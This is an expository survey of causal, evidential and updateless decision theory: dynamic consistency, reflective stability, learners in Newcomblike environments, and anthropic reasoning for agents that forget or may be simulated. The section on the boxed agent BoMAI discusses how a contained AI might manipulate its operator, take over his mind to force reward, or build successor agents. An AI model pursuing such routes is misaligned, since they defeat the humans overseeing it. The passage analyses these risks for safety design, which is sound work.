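The proof uses the screening-off condition mainly in its last step, where changing the act at one history doesn't affect the rest of the tree. Perfect memory lets the agent tell its histories apart and plan for each separately, while forgetful agents raise other problems.

Bayes' rule keeps the agent's later probabilities consistent with the ones it used to plan. For example, an investor would sell a share only if she thought the chance of bankruptcy was above 50%. By Bayes' rule, that chance would be 40% after a bad report, so she plans to keep the share if the report is bad. If she then overreacts to a bad report and puts the chance at 60%, she sells, even though her aims and the evidence are the same as those she planned for.

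The utility function must also stay the same, or the later choices will serve different aims, as with Meacham's agent who expects to stop caring about happiness. The horizon matters for a similar reason. Suppose an agent cares only about what it receives today and tomorrow, and owns a bond worth $5 that gains $1 a day. It prefers $6 tomorrow to $5 today, so it waits. The next day it prefers $7 a day later to $6 immediately, so it waits again, and it never cashes the bond. With a fixed last day, it would cash the bond on that day, as planned. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give their agents a fixed lifetime to avoid this kind of inconsistency.

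When planned and actual choices agree, a computer can solve a decision tree by *folding back*, which means replacing each branch with a single number and working towards the root. According to *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012), such procedures could not be in general use without this agreement.

### Hold or sell

An agent can decline an investment and keep 4, or invest. If it invests, it sees a good or a bad signal, each with probability 1/2, and then holds or sells. After a good signal, holding pays 10 and selling pays 6. After a bad one, holding pays nothing and selling pays 3.

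Expectimax starts with the last choice. The agent would hold on a good signal and sell on a bad one, so taking the risk is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 3 = 6.5. That is more than 4, so the agent takes the risk. Comparing whole policies gives the same answer, as the middle column of this table shows.

| Policy | Value if the signal is always 50/50 | Value if the market reads the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
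| Decline | 4 | 4 |
| Take the risk, hold on good, sell on bad | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Take the risk, hold on both | 5 | 9 |
| Take the risk, sell on both | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Take the risk, sell on good, hold on bad | 3 | 5.4 |

In the right-hand column, investors see the agent's policy before the market produces the signal. If the policy is to hold on a bad signal, the probability of a good signal is 90%, perhaps because investors trust owners who don't panic. Otherwise it is still 50%. Holding on both signals is now worth 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 0 = 9, more than any other policy.

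An agent that chooses step by step still gets 6.5. After a bad signal it sells, because selling pays 3 and holding pays nothing. The market predicts this, which makes the good signal only 50% likely.

The proof breaks down here. An agent that always holds sees the bad signal 10% of the time, and holding then leaves it 3 worse off than selling would. If nothing else changed, switching to selling on bad signals would raise its expected payoff by 0.1 · 3, from 9 to 9.3. But the switch also makes good signals rarer, so its expected payoff falls to 6.5.

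### When the market reads the policy

The right-hand column doesn't specify whether the market reads the policy before or after the agent chooses it. A CDT agent's choice depends on this order, even if the agent can choose a whole policy at the start and bind itself to it.

Suppose the market will read the policy after the agent has chosen it. The choice then affects what the market reads, which influences the signal. A CDT agent counts this effect, compares 9 with 6.5, and binds itself to holding on both signals. The binding matters because an agent free to reconsider would sell on a bad signal, and the market would find that out by reading its code.

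Now suppose the market did its reading yesterday, by analysing the algorithm with which the agent will choose its policy today. Let g be the probability of a good signal. The agent can no longer affect g, so its CDT calculation treats g as fixed:

Hold on both: 10g

Hold on good, sell on bad: 10g + 3(1 − g)

Unless a good signal is certain (g = 1), the second policy is better by 3(1 − g), so the agent plans to sell on bad signals. If the market's analysis was accurate, it predicted this plan, so g is 0.5 and the agent gets 6.5.

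A UDT agent holds on both signals in each case. It takes into account the link between its choice and yesterday's analysis, because the market computed the output of the same algorithm. This reasoning depends on what the market analyzed. If the market had analyzed only an obsolete program unrelated to the agent's present choice, the UDT agent would also treat g as fixed and sell on bad signals.

| | Market reads the policy after the choice | Market analysed the algorithm before the choice |
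| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT, one act at a time | Sells on bad, 6.5 | Sells on bad, 6.5 |
| CDT, binding itself to a policy at the start | Holds on both, 9 | Sells on bad, 6.5 |
| UDT | Holds on both, 9 | Holds on both, 9 |

Everitt and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which timing matters in the same way. The agent may first pay $300,000 for a contract that makes it pay a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Under the contract, one-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. A CDT agent signs if the predictor has yet to make her prediction, since she will then expect it to one-box and put in the million. It ends up with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. If she has already made the prediction, the CDT agent refuses the contract because it would be a waste of money. An evidential agent never signs, because it one-boxes anyway.

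### One sequential version of CDT and two of EDT

Everitt and colleagues extended CDT and EDT from single choices to long interactions. Their agent faces a hidden state s, such as the contents of a box or an infection it may have. This state can influence both what the agent observes and what it does. They found two natural ways to extend EDT but only one to extend CDT.

An evidential agent treats its own act as evidence about s. If it will act many times, it can condition on its next act alone, using P(s | h, a), or on its whole future policy π, using P(s | h, π). These probabilities can differ because the agent's plan for later acts may be evidence about s before it carries out any of them.

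Their example is a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent has an even chance of being infected and loses 10 if an infection goes untreated. It can pay a doctor 4 to test for the parasite and remove it. If it doesn't go, it may meet a kitten, which it would enjoy petting. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting is evidence of infection. The agent that conditions on its whole policy treats this future refusal as evidence, from the start, that it is healthy. Its probability of infection falls below 40%, the level below which skipping the doctor is worthwhile, so it doesn't go. The agent that conditions only on its next act doesn't count the future refusal as evidence, so it goes to the doctor.

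A CDT agent goes to the doctor and would also pet the kitten. It has no second version because an intervention on an act is not evidence about the causes of that act. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same probability for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone. For each hidden state, the probability of a future sequence of observations is a product with one factor per step. To find the probability of the next observation, we sum over everything that might follow it. The later factors sum to 1 and drop out, leaving a formula in which the later acts don't appear:

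P(e | h, do(π)) = Σ P(s | h) · P(e | s, h, π(h))

This is consistent with the market example, where a CDT agent got more by choosing a policy than by choosing acts. The causal graph that Everitt and colleagues use has nodes only for the hidden state, the acts and the observations, so nothing in it can respond to a policy that the agent has just adopted. The contract in their version of Newcomb's problem can influence the predictor only because signing it is an act.

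Their result also falls short of the equivalence proved above, because it concerns only the *next* observation. On their definition, a CDT agent treats its past acts as evidence about s, but not its present act. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the boxes are opened one step after the agent chooses, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. When planning, the agent predicts that at the second step it will expect $990,000 if it took one box and $11,000 if it took two. It therefore one-boxes, although it would two-box if the payment were immediate. An agent that intervened on its whole policy at the start would two-box in both cases. For a causal theory's recommendations not to depend on such delays, the agent has to remember its past acts as interventions and learn about s only from what it observed afterwards, as in the expectimax recursion above.

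Whoever writes the model partly decides what counts as a hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that for any model there is another with the same probabilities for acts and observations but only one possible hidden state. In the new model, the uncertainty about s becomes randomness in how the environment responds to the act. The evidential agents behave as before, but the CDT agent now agrees with the version of EDT that conditions on its next act. You can't tell from any record of acts and observations which model is right, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how to divide the uncertainty between the hidden state and the environment's response.

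*Subjective Causality* (2024) derives an agent's causal model from its preferences among interventions. It predicts that agents that use causal models will be dynamically consistent over sequences of basic interventions, but finds that models in the style of David Lewis lose some of that consistency.

### Christiano's remark on reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from the rewards it receives. The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the equivalence to this setting in December 2015, in a comment on *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning*, a post by a user called IAFF-User-111. As he read the post, the policy affects the environment only through the agent's acts. Conditioning on an act is then the same as intervening on it, so EDT and CDT agree. UDT agrees with them too, because what the agent would do after observing X affects only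 what happens after X, so updating on X first makes no difference. Christiano named forgetful agents as a possible exception.

The post's author replied that the setting was more general, because its model gave a probability for each course of events *given a policy*, and such a model can include correlations that don't run through the agent's acts. Christiano agreed. He had assumed a model that takes a state and an act and returns the next state, which builds in the screening-off condition. He had also suggested that capturing other correlations would seem to require a richer model than reinforcement learning researchers usually use.

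He added a complication for agents that are uncertain about their own behaviour because they haven't finished computing it. Such an agent can't in general calculate an expected payoff by summing over the possible courses of events. If it learns to estimate the payoff directly and separately learns a probability for each possible payoff, the direct estimate needn't equal the average implied by those probabilities.

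### The exchange about an episodic agent

The same issue came up in 2019 over a specific AI design. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a post by Michael Cohen, describes an agent called BoMAI, which works in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator gives it rewards, and the episode ends when he leaves the room. BoMAI cares only about its reward in the current episode and plans by expectimax. Cohen wanted to show that BoMAI would have no reason to seek power in the outside world.

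One commenter asked whether BoMAI might manipulate the world so that the same episode happened many times, or trade rewards with its counterparts in the episodes before and after. Cohen answered that BoMAI follows causal decision theory (CDT). The commenter then raised another worry, that BoMAI might have an incentive to build agents that don't follow CDT, because CDT isn't reflectively stable.

Someone else replied that BoMAI is really updateless within an episode. They found it hard to see how it could be unstable, since it cares about nothing beyond the episode. They added that BoMAI could create another agent only by persuading the operator to do it, and the operator would have to leave the room to do that, which would end the episode. Perhaps BoMAI could take over the operator's mind and create the agent there, but then it might as well make him give it the maximum reward.

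Cohen agreed, with a correction. BoMAI is updateless in that it can fix its policy at the start, but it isn't an updateless decision theorist, because it assumes that its choice of policy matters only through the resulting acts. It therefore gets the same result whether it computes expectimax as it goes or all at once at the start. The policy fixed at the start already covers every position it might reach, and in each position it would repeat the same calculation, which Cohen said is CDT.

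He then concluded that CDT is reflectively stable if a policy affects the world only through the acts it produces. He had never considered this before and thought it could easily be wrong.

Another comment used the equivalence to simplify the design. If BoMAI optimises the total reward of an episode from the start, the operator doesn't need to enter a reward at every step. He could enter one total whenever he liked, and BoMAI would have less reason to keep him in the room.

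### Testing the stability claim

Cohen's conclusion follows from the proof above if we also assume that the agent believes a new decision rule would affect the world only through the acts it produced. Suppose the agent has reached history h and can replace its rule without penalty. Any new rule will produce some policy π from then on, so the agent values the replacement at V(π | h), which is at most B(h). It expects to get B(h) by keeping expectimax, so it sees no gain in changing.

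The *rule*, as well as the policy, must affect outcomes only through the agent's acts. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a "mind police" that destroys any agent it judges to be using a certain decision theory. It could destroy one of two agents with identical policies and spare the other because they arrived at those policies in different ways. An agent that expected to meet the mind police might well change its rule, even if it went on acting as before. The comparison also assumes that the replacement has no better information or hardware, since a faster computer can be worth having even when the old decision rule has no fault.

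This is stability in the weaker sense. The agent sees no gain in changing its rule, but it would be indifferent to a change that leaves its acts the same, such as becoming a lookup table of those acts. It would also accept a UDT successor, provided it believed the successor would share its model of the world and break ties the same way. It therefore fails Yudkowsky's stricter test, which requires an agent to build *only* successors that think as it does.

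The proof uses the agent's own probabilities throughout, so the agent's stability depends on whether it believes the screening-off condition, not on whether the condition is true. Suppose the market reads policies, but the agent is certain that the signal is always 50/50. It calculates that holding on both signals is worth 5 and selling on bad ones is worth 6.5, so it sees no gain in rewriting itself, although doing so to hold on both would bring it 9. Conversely, an agent that wrongly believes the market will read its policy may bind itself to holding on both and get 5 instead of 6.5.

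Experience may not correct the first mistake. The agent sells on bad signals, so the market gives it good signals half the time, just as its model predicts. The model is wrong only about policies that the agent never adopts. Cohen makes the same point about BoMAI's world-models in the discussion of his post. A model loses credibility when it mispredicts what happens under the policy the agent follows, but the agent never tests the model's predictions about other policies.

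A CDT agent can be stable without believing the whole screening-off condition. It is enough for the agent to expect that nothing will respond to its rule *from now on*, except through its acts. If it knows that the market analysed its algorithm yesterday, it still sees no gain in becoming an agent that always holds, because the change would come too late to affect the analysis. UDT would recommend a different policy in that case, so the full condition is still needed for the two theories to agree.

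Cohen's answer resolves the worry about motives for BoMAI. BoMAI's world-models take a string of acts as input and return observations and rewards, and BoMAI plans as if it had influence only through its acts. It would therefore see no benefit in a successor with a different decision theory, even if the world outside the room were full of predictors.

### Learners in Newcomblike environments

Many reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error, without starting from a model, and keep a running estimate of how much reward follows each act in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what happens to these *value-based* learners when the environment responds to their policy as well as to their acts.

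The motivating example is a self-driving car that learns by choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving does better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they never take risks, drivers start cutting in front of them. The careful policy then makes journeys longer and loses some of its safety benefit, which the experiment with single days could not have revealed.

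Bell and colleagues represent such cases as *Newcomblike decision processes*, in which the rewards and the next state may depend directly on the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The opaque box is worth 10 when full and the transparent one is worth 5. One-boxing then brings 10p on average and two-boxing brings 10p + 5. Two-boxing looks better by 5 at every p, yet a policy's overall reward is

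p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. The usual equation for optimal values in reinforcement learning, which has the same form as the expectimax recursion, therefore fails for the best policy.

Call a policy *ratifiable* if every act it ever takes is at least as good as the alternatives, given that the policy is in force. Suppose a learner comes to favour the acts with the highest estimated value, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. By the main theorem, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to two-box, so if a learner that keeps exploring settles on a policy, its reward is 5, although 10 was available.

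The same reasoning applies to the market that reads policies. Suppose the episode repeats many times, and the chance of a good signal rises smoothly with the probability that the learner holds on a bad one. After a bad signal, the learner gets nothing if it holds and 3 if it sells. If its behavior settles, it sells on bad signals and earns 6.5 per episode. It ends up doing the same thing as the step-by-step CDT agent, without reasoning about causes.

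A learner that stops exploring can settle on any policy that always takes the same act in a given state, because it may never find out that an alternative would have earned more reward. In Newcomb's problem, it might one-box forever because it never tried two-boxing often enough to switch. One-boxing gives it the best reward there, but only by luck, and the same lack of exploration could leave it with a bad policy in another problem.

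Some learners never settle on a policy in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find it. The agent survives, for a reward of 10, only if it goes to the other city. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability. A common type of learner takes the act that currently looks best, except for a small and shrinking fraction of random tries. It can't adopt an even mixture, so it keeps switching between the cities. Other learners choose acts with probabilities that depend smoothly on the acts' estimated values, and they favor the best-looking act more strongly over time. In simulations of a slightly asymmetric version, where going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is best, these learners reliably found the right mixture if that preference strengthened slowly enough.

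Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which even these learners almost surely never converge. Its only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and the rewards push the learner away from that policy whenever it gets close. They conjecture that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, if the reward is −10 for a loss and 1 for a win. Their simulations support this, but they haven't proved it.

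Some value-based learners do well in such environments, for example by finding the best strategy in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy. The failures come from attaching values to acts. An agent that attaches values to whole policies, and tries each for long enough, tends towards the policy with the highest reward, because its environment responds to each policy while the agent is using it. Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn to predict reward from a description of the policy, but leave open how practical these are.

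### Recent work on agents that model their own policy

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) build a small learner for environments that depend on the agent's policy. They mention markets that form expectations about the agent as one example. The theory behind the learner, *infra-Bayesianism*, changes how an agent updates. When an observation rules out a branch of events, an ordinary Bayesian agent drops that branch from its calculations, but an infra-Bayesian agent records the value the branch contributed and adds it to the value it can still obtain.

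A simplified calculation shows how this could help in the market example. After a bad signal, an ordinary agent compares 0 for holding with 3 for selling. An agent that kept the value of the good branch for each policy would compare 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 0 = 9 for holding with 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 3 = 6.5 for selling, and would hold. It has updated on the signal, but it still ranks policies as it did at the start. In the full theory, the agent works with sets of hypotheses to which it assigns no probabilities, and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

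Aryal and colleagues report that their agent finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. The result is a proof of concept, because the program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it doesn't yet cover long episodes like those in the equivalence proof.

Other researchers have changed what the agent predicts. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes an environment model, which predicts observations given acts, from a joint model, which predicts both acts and observations. A joint model can capture correlations between acts and observations that an environment model leaves out. But it describes what happens under the agent's current policy, and an agent comparing policies also needs to know what would happen under the others.

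*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent may notice that others resemble it, perhaps because the same company trained them from the same base model. Its own choice is then evidence about theirs, so it reasons roughly as EDT recommends and cooperates with an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent's hypotheses include the true one, repeated interaction leads it close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are.

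Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if an agent's prior gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions, its policy always carries some information about its environment, even before it has observed anything. A world containing several similar agents has a shorter description than one in which every agent is different, because one program can serve for all of them. This result bears directly on the screening-off condition, so an agent with this prior can't assume that UDT and CDT will recommend the same policy. But the correlation alone gives a CDT agent no reason to change its decision rule, because changing its own program would not change the other agents' programs.

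## Agents that forget, are copied or may be simulated

The proof that choosing acts one at a time gives the same result as choosing a whole policy assumes an agent with perfect memory. An agent that can't tell two of its decision points apart must use the same plan at both. This happens to agents that forget, have copies or may be in a simulation. Such an agent needs a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which of several indistinguishable moments it is in, or which copy or simulation it is. Whether CDT recommends the ex ante optimal policy then depends on how the agent forms these beliefs.

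### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver must leave the motorway at the second of two exits to get home, which is worth 4 to him. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, and missing both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches the second he doesn't remember passing the first, so he can't follow a plan to pass the first and take the second. He can only choose a probability p and drive on with that probability at any exit he reaches, for example by rolling a die.

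He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and misses both exits with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of V is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to go on with probability 2/3. That plan is worth 4/3, compared with 1 for always going on and 0 for always exiting.

Suppose the driver can't randomise, so his best plan is to go on at every intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein, quoted in the notes *paradox of the absentminded driver*, describe what he would think on reaching one. He expects to pass both intersections, so he gives a probability of ½ to being at each. Exiting is then worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2, while going on is worth only 1. He now wants to exit, although he has learned nothing new and his preferences are the same. But if he concludes that he would also have exited at the first intersection, then he must be at the first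 one now, and he should go on.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the driver has different things to consider when he plans and when he acts, but deny that this is a paradox. One difference is that he sets p for both intersections when he plans, while at an intersection he controls only the decision there and has to take the other as given. A CDT agent also takes its other decisions as given when it evaluates an act, so the natural test for it is again whether a policy is ratifiable, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it would stick to it.

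Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* connects the driver's case to Newcomblike problems because his two decisions are logically correlated. The correlation comes only from his imperfect memory, as he faces no predictor and has no twin.

### Weighting each location by its visits

To evaluate an act, the driver needs a probability that he is at the first intersection. One rule gives each location a credence proportional to the number of times he expects to visit it:

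P(s) = N(s) / Σ N(s′)

Here N(s) is the expected number of visits to location s under his policy, and the sum runs over all the locations where he might be. Philosophers call this rule the *self-indication assumption*. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call it *generalised thirding*, a name that comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. In the puzzle, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they wake her once, and if it lands tails they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking. "Halfers" think that on waking she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, while "thirders" think it should be 1/3, because only a third of her expected wakings follow heads.

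The driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability p. If p is 2/3, the rule gives the first intersection a credence of 3/5 and the second 2/5. Going on at the first takes him to the second, where his policy is worth ⅓ · 4 + ⅔ · 1 = 2. His two acts are therefore worth

Exit: 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 1.6

Go on: 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Both figures are higher than 4/3, the plan's expected value before he sets out, because the rule counts a trip twice if it reaches both intersections, and those trips turn out better on average.

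The same calculation for any p shows how much he would gain by going on instead of exiting:

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of V and the denominator is the expected number of decisions. A CDT driver who uses this rule therefore prefers to go on exactly when raising p slightly would improve the plan. If he expects always to exit, he gains 4 by going on, and if he expects always to go on, he gains 1 by exiting. The best plan is thus the only ratifiable one. A driver who can't randomise has no ratifiable policy, which is why his reasoning keeps switching between exiting and going on.

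### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor proved the result for a much broader class of environments in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). In these environments, the agent passes through a series of states, each of which produces an observation. The agent sees only the current observation and remembers nothing earlier. Its act determines the next state, possibly with some randomness, until it reaches a final state that has a utility. A policy assigns a probability to each act for each observation. Taylor assumes that the agent can expect to finish after a finite number of steps.

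Her theorem states that every ex ante optimal policy in such an environment is one that CDT can follow if it weights states by expected visits. To see why, let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of doing a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose that on some observation the policy sometimes prescribes a, although CDT prefers b. Now shift a small probability ε from a to b on that observation. The policy's ex ante value changes by approximately

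ε · Σ N(s) · (Q(s, b) − Q(s, a))

The sum runs over the states that produce the observation. The approximation ignores runs in which the shift changes the agent's act more than once, which hardly matter when ε is small because their probability is of order ε². Because the agent's credence in each of these states is proportional to N(s), the sum equals the gain that CDT expects from b, multiplied by the expected number of times the agent makes the observation. If CDT expects a gain, the shift improves the policy, so the policy wasn't optimal.

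Evidential agents need a different rule. In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld argued that EDT can follow the ex ante optimal policy if it uses a form of halfing, which keeps the probability of each complete history and divides it equally among the moments in that history when the agent makes the same observation. An evidential driver already treats his choice of p as settling what he does at both intersections. If he also gave double weight to trips with two intersections, he would count them twice over. The four combinations lead the original driver to these policies:

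| | Weights locations by expected visits | Halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | Goes on with probability 0.67, worth 1.333 | Goes on with probability 0.74, worth 1.316 |
| EDT | Goes on with probability 0.53, worth 1.275 | Goes on with probability 0.67, worth 1.333 |

Oesterheld added that his result fails, as Vincent Conitzer had shown, if the agent also considers correlations between its choices on *different* observations. Taylor leaves open how to extend her theorem to environments that don't separate the agent cleanly from the world, such as one where the agent simulates its predictor.

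### Ratifiable policies that are not optimal

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false, because CDT with this rule can also follow policies that are far from optimal. Wei Dai gave a simple example in a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a 2019 post that builds on the theorem. He changed the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for going on past both. A plan is now worth

V(p) = (1 − p) + 2p²

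The driver should always go on, for a payoff of 2. But if he expects always to exit, he will conclude that any intersection he reaches is the first, where exiting gives him 1. He also expects that if he went on, he would exit at the second intersection and get nothing. So he exits, as he expected to, and gets 1 instead of 2.

He is stuck at a local optimum, because the slope of V is −1 + 4p, which is negative when p is zero. If he raised p slightly, then whenever he passed the first exit he would usually take the worthless second one. A positive p beats always exiting only when it is above 1/2. A CDT agent never considers such a large change, because it varies one act and holds the other fixed. In effect it checks only the slope of V at the policy it expects to follow, which doesn't show whether V is higher elsewhere.

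Even the worst plan passes this test. At p = 1/4, the slope of V is zero and V is at its minimum, 0.875. The driver has a credence of 4/5 that this is the first intersection and values both acts at 0.8, so sees no reason to change.

Taylor compares such policies to poor Nash equilibria in cooperative games. UDT avoids them by comparing the values of whole policies. Even UDT 1.0, which chooses the best output for one input at a time, chooses correctly in Dai's example, because the driver receives the same input at both intersections and changing the output changes both decisions. *CDT=EDT=UDT* originally equated UDT 1.0 with CDT under the self-indication assumption. After Dai's comment, its author added a correction that ranks UDT 1.0 first, EDT with halfing second and CDT third in their ability to coordinate the agent's decisions.

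Taylor's theorem therefore allows a CDT agent to follow the ex ante optimal policy but doesn't guarantee that it will. The agent would also have to expect itself to follow that policy rather than one of the others, and the theorem gives no reason why it should.

### The simulation argument for one-boxing

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor predicts by running an exact simulation of the agent. The simulated agent sees the same boxes and thinks the same thoughts, so an agent facing the boxes can't tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, its act causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal discussed versions of this idea in 2005 and 2006.

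One-boxing in the simulation gains $1,000,000 for the real agent, while one-boxing in reality costs $1,000. With a credence of 1/2 in each, Cooper and colleagues calculate that CDT prefers one-boxing by

½ · $1,000,000 − ½ · $1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing is better whenever the agent thinks the chance that it is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. The argument assumes that a simulated agent would care how much money the real one gets. The agent thinks its act causes either the prediction or its own payout, but it doesn't know which. Because it never supposes that its act affects both, the argument doesn't require any logical dependence.

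The argument also works when the boxes are transparent. *CDT=EDT=UDT* describes a version in which the small box contains $100. The predictor simulates the agent in front of two full boxes and puts $1,000 in the real large box only if the simulated agent leaves the small one. A CDT agent that assumes the money it sees is real takes both boxes, but an agent that might be simulated can't be sure of that.

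If the agent expects to take only the large box, it will see two full boxes once in the simulation and once in reality, so it gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. Taking one box leads to $1,000 in either case. Taking both leads to $1,100 if the boxes are real but only $100 if they are simulated, an average of $600, so the agent takes one box. If it instead expects to take both, it will see a full large box only in the simulation, where it could do better by taking one box, so two-boxing is not ratifiable.

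In counterfactual mugging, an agent that updates on what it hears will also pay if Omega simulates its response to the request for $100 whenever the coin lands heads. On hearing the request, the agent is equally likely to be in the simulation after heads or in the real world after tails, so it doesn't know how the coin landed. Paying then has an expected gain of $4,950, the same as the ex ante value of a policy of paying.

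### A predictor who is sometimes wrong

A perfect simulation makes a perfect prediction, so an imperfect predictor needs a different model. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time. In advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. They suppose that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she fills the opaque box with probability ½. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. She therefore fills it for one-boxers with probability ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = 0.75, as required.

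This is Sleeping Beauty again, since the agent decides once after heads and twice after tails. A halfer's credence in being the simulation is 1/4 and a thirder's is 1/3. Both one-box, and the thirder does so by a margin of

⅓ · $1,000,000 − ⅔ · $1,000 ≈ $332,667

The choice between the two rules matters only when the predictor is barely better than chance. In the same kind of model with a smaller probability of simulation, a thirder one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, the threshold at which one-boxing becomes the ex ante optimal policy. A halfer one-boxes only above about 50.10%, and so two-boxes between the two thresholds, where one-boxing is the better policy.

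### The predictor may not simulate anyone

The obvious objection is that a predictor need not simulate anyone. She might use a questionnaire, a brain scan or the agent's record in similar problems. An agent that knows she predicts this way has no ordinary reason to think it might be a simulation, so CDT again recommends two-boxing.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway and consider that it may be an entity in the predictor's mind. They argue that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. The prediction always matches the agent's act, so on this view the agent should treat it as an exact copy.

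A twin Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier version shows how demanding this is. Suppose the agent wants the first player to do well and has a credence of 1/2 in being each player. Cooperating lowers the first player's payoff by 1 if the agent is the first player, and raises it by 2 if the agent is the second. The expected gain from cooperating is ½ · 2 − ½ · 1 = ½, so the agent cooperates. But suppose the twins wear shoes of different colours, so each can see which twin she is. Cooper and colleagues point out that a CDT agent that considers only entities sharing its observations may no longer be able to follow the ex ante optimal policy. To keep the result, the agent has to give some credence to being the twin with the other shoes.

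The reply therefore changes the argument considerably. The original version relied on the factual possibility that the agent's experiences were taking place inside a computer. The extended version requires the agent to be unsure where it is because something elsewhere behaves as it does. Someone who accepts CDT because an agent should consider only what it can cause may well reject this requirement, since an agent that knows which shoes it is wearing also knows which acts it can cause.

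### Dependence without exact copies

Cooper and colleagues mainly ask whether the approach works when the dependence is more complicated than in Newcomb's problem. In their setting, the agent chooses a policy π, which assigns a probability to each act. Other parts of the world, called *dependants*, follow policies determined by π through a *dependence function* F. If F(π) = π, the dependant is effectively a copy of the agent. A policy's ex ante value is the agent's expected utility given π and the dependants' resulting policies.

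Their running example is a bank robber, Dorothea, who must decide whether to testify against her twin, Theodora. Theodora faces the same choice twice, because a sleeping drug erases her memory of the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates.

In the first version, Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

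F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is exactly how Theodora would behave if she ran three independent simulations of Dorothea each time, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it with probability 1/6. Six simulated Dorotheas and one real one each make a decision, so Dorothea's credence that she is the real one is 1/7. The ex ante optimal policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, and a CDT agent can follow it. But a CDT agent can also always defect, or cooperate with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy of all.

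An exact model of this kind exists only if F is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts that can be written without negative coefficients. For example, no simulation model can produce a dependant that cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent cooperates. When p is 0, every simulation defects and the dependant must defect too, so it must defect whenever all the simulations do. When p is 1/2, the formula requires the dependant to cooperate for certain, but any finite number of simulations might all defect by chance, and the dependant would then have to defect.

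The second version of the robbery has no exact model either. A drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, so she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. On each occasion, Theodora's probability of cooperating is the square root of that number. A square root is not a polynomial, so Cooper and colleagues use an approximation. Theodora could run many simulations of Dorothea and apply F to the fraction that cooperate. With enough simulations, CDT's only ratifiable policy is always to cooperate, which is also the ex ante optimal policy.

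Such approximations exist whenever F is *continuous*, meaning that small changes in the agent's policy never make a dependant's policy jump. As the approximations improve, some sequence of policies that CDT can follow approaches the ex ante optimal ones. This result is weaker than it seems, because many other policies are also limits of this kind if the approximations are chosen oddly. The result is stronger when only one policy is ex ante optimal, because that policy is then a limit for every sequence of approximations.

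A third approach relies on CDT considering only small departures from the policy the agent expects to follow. The simulation model then needs to be right only near that policy, and it can differ between policies. This works exactly when F is *differentiable*, meaning it has a well-defined rate of change at every policy. The agent has to believe that its policy is evidence about which simulations exist but doesn't cause them to exist.

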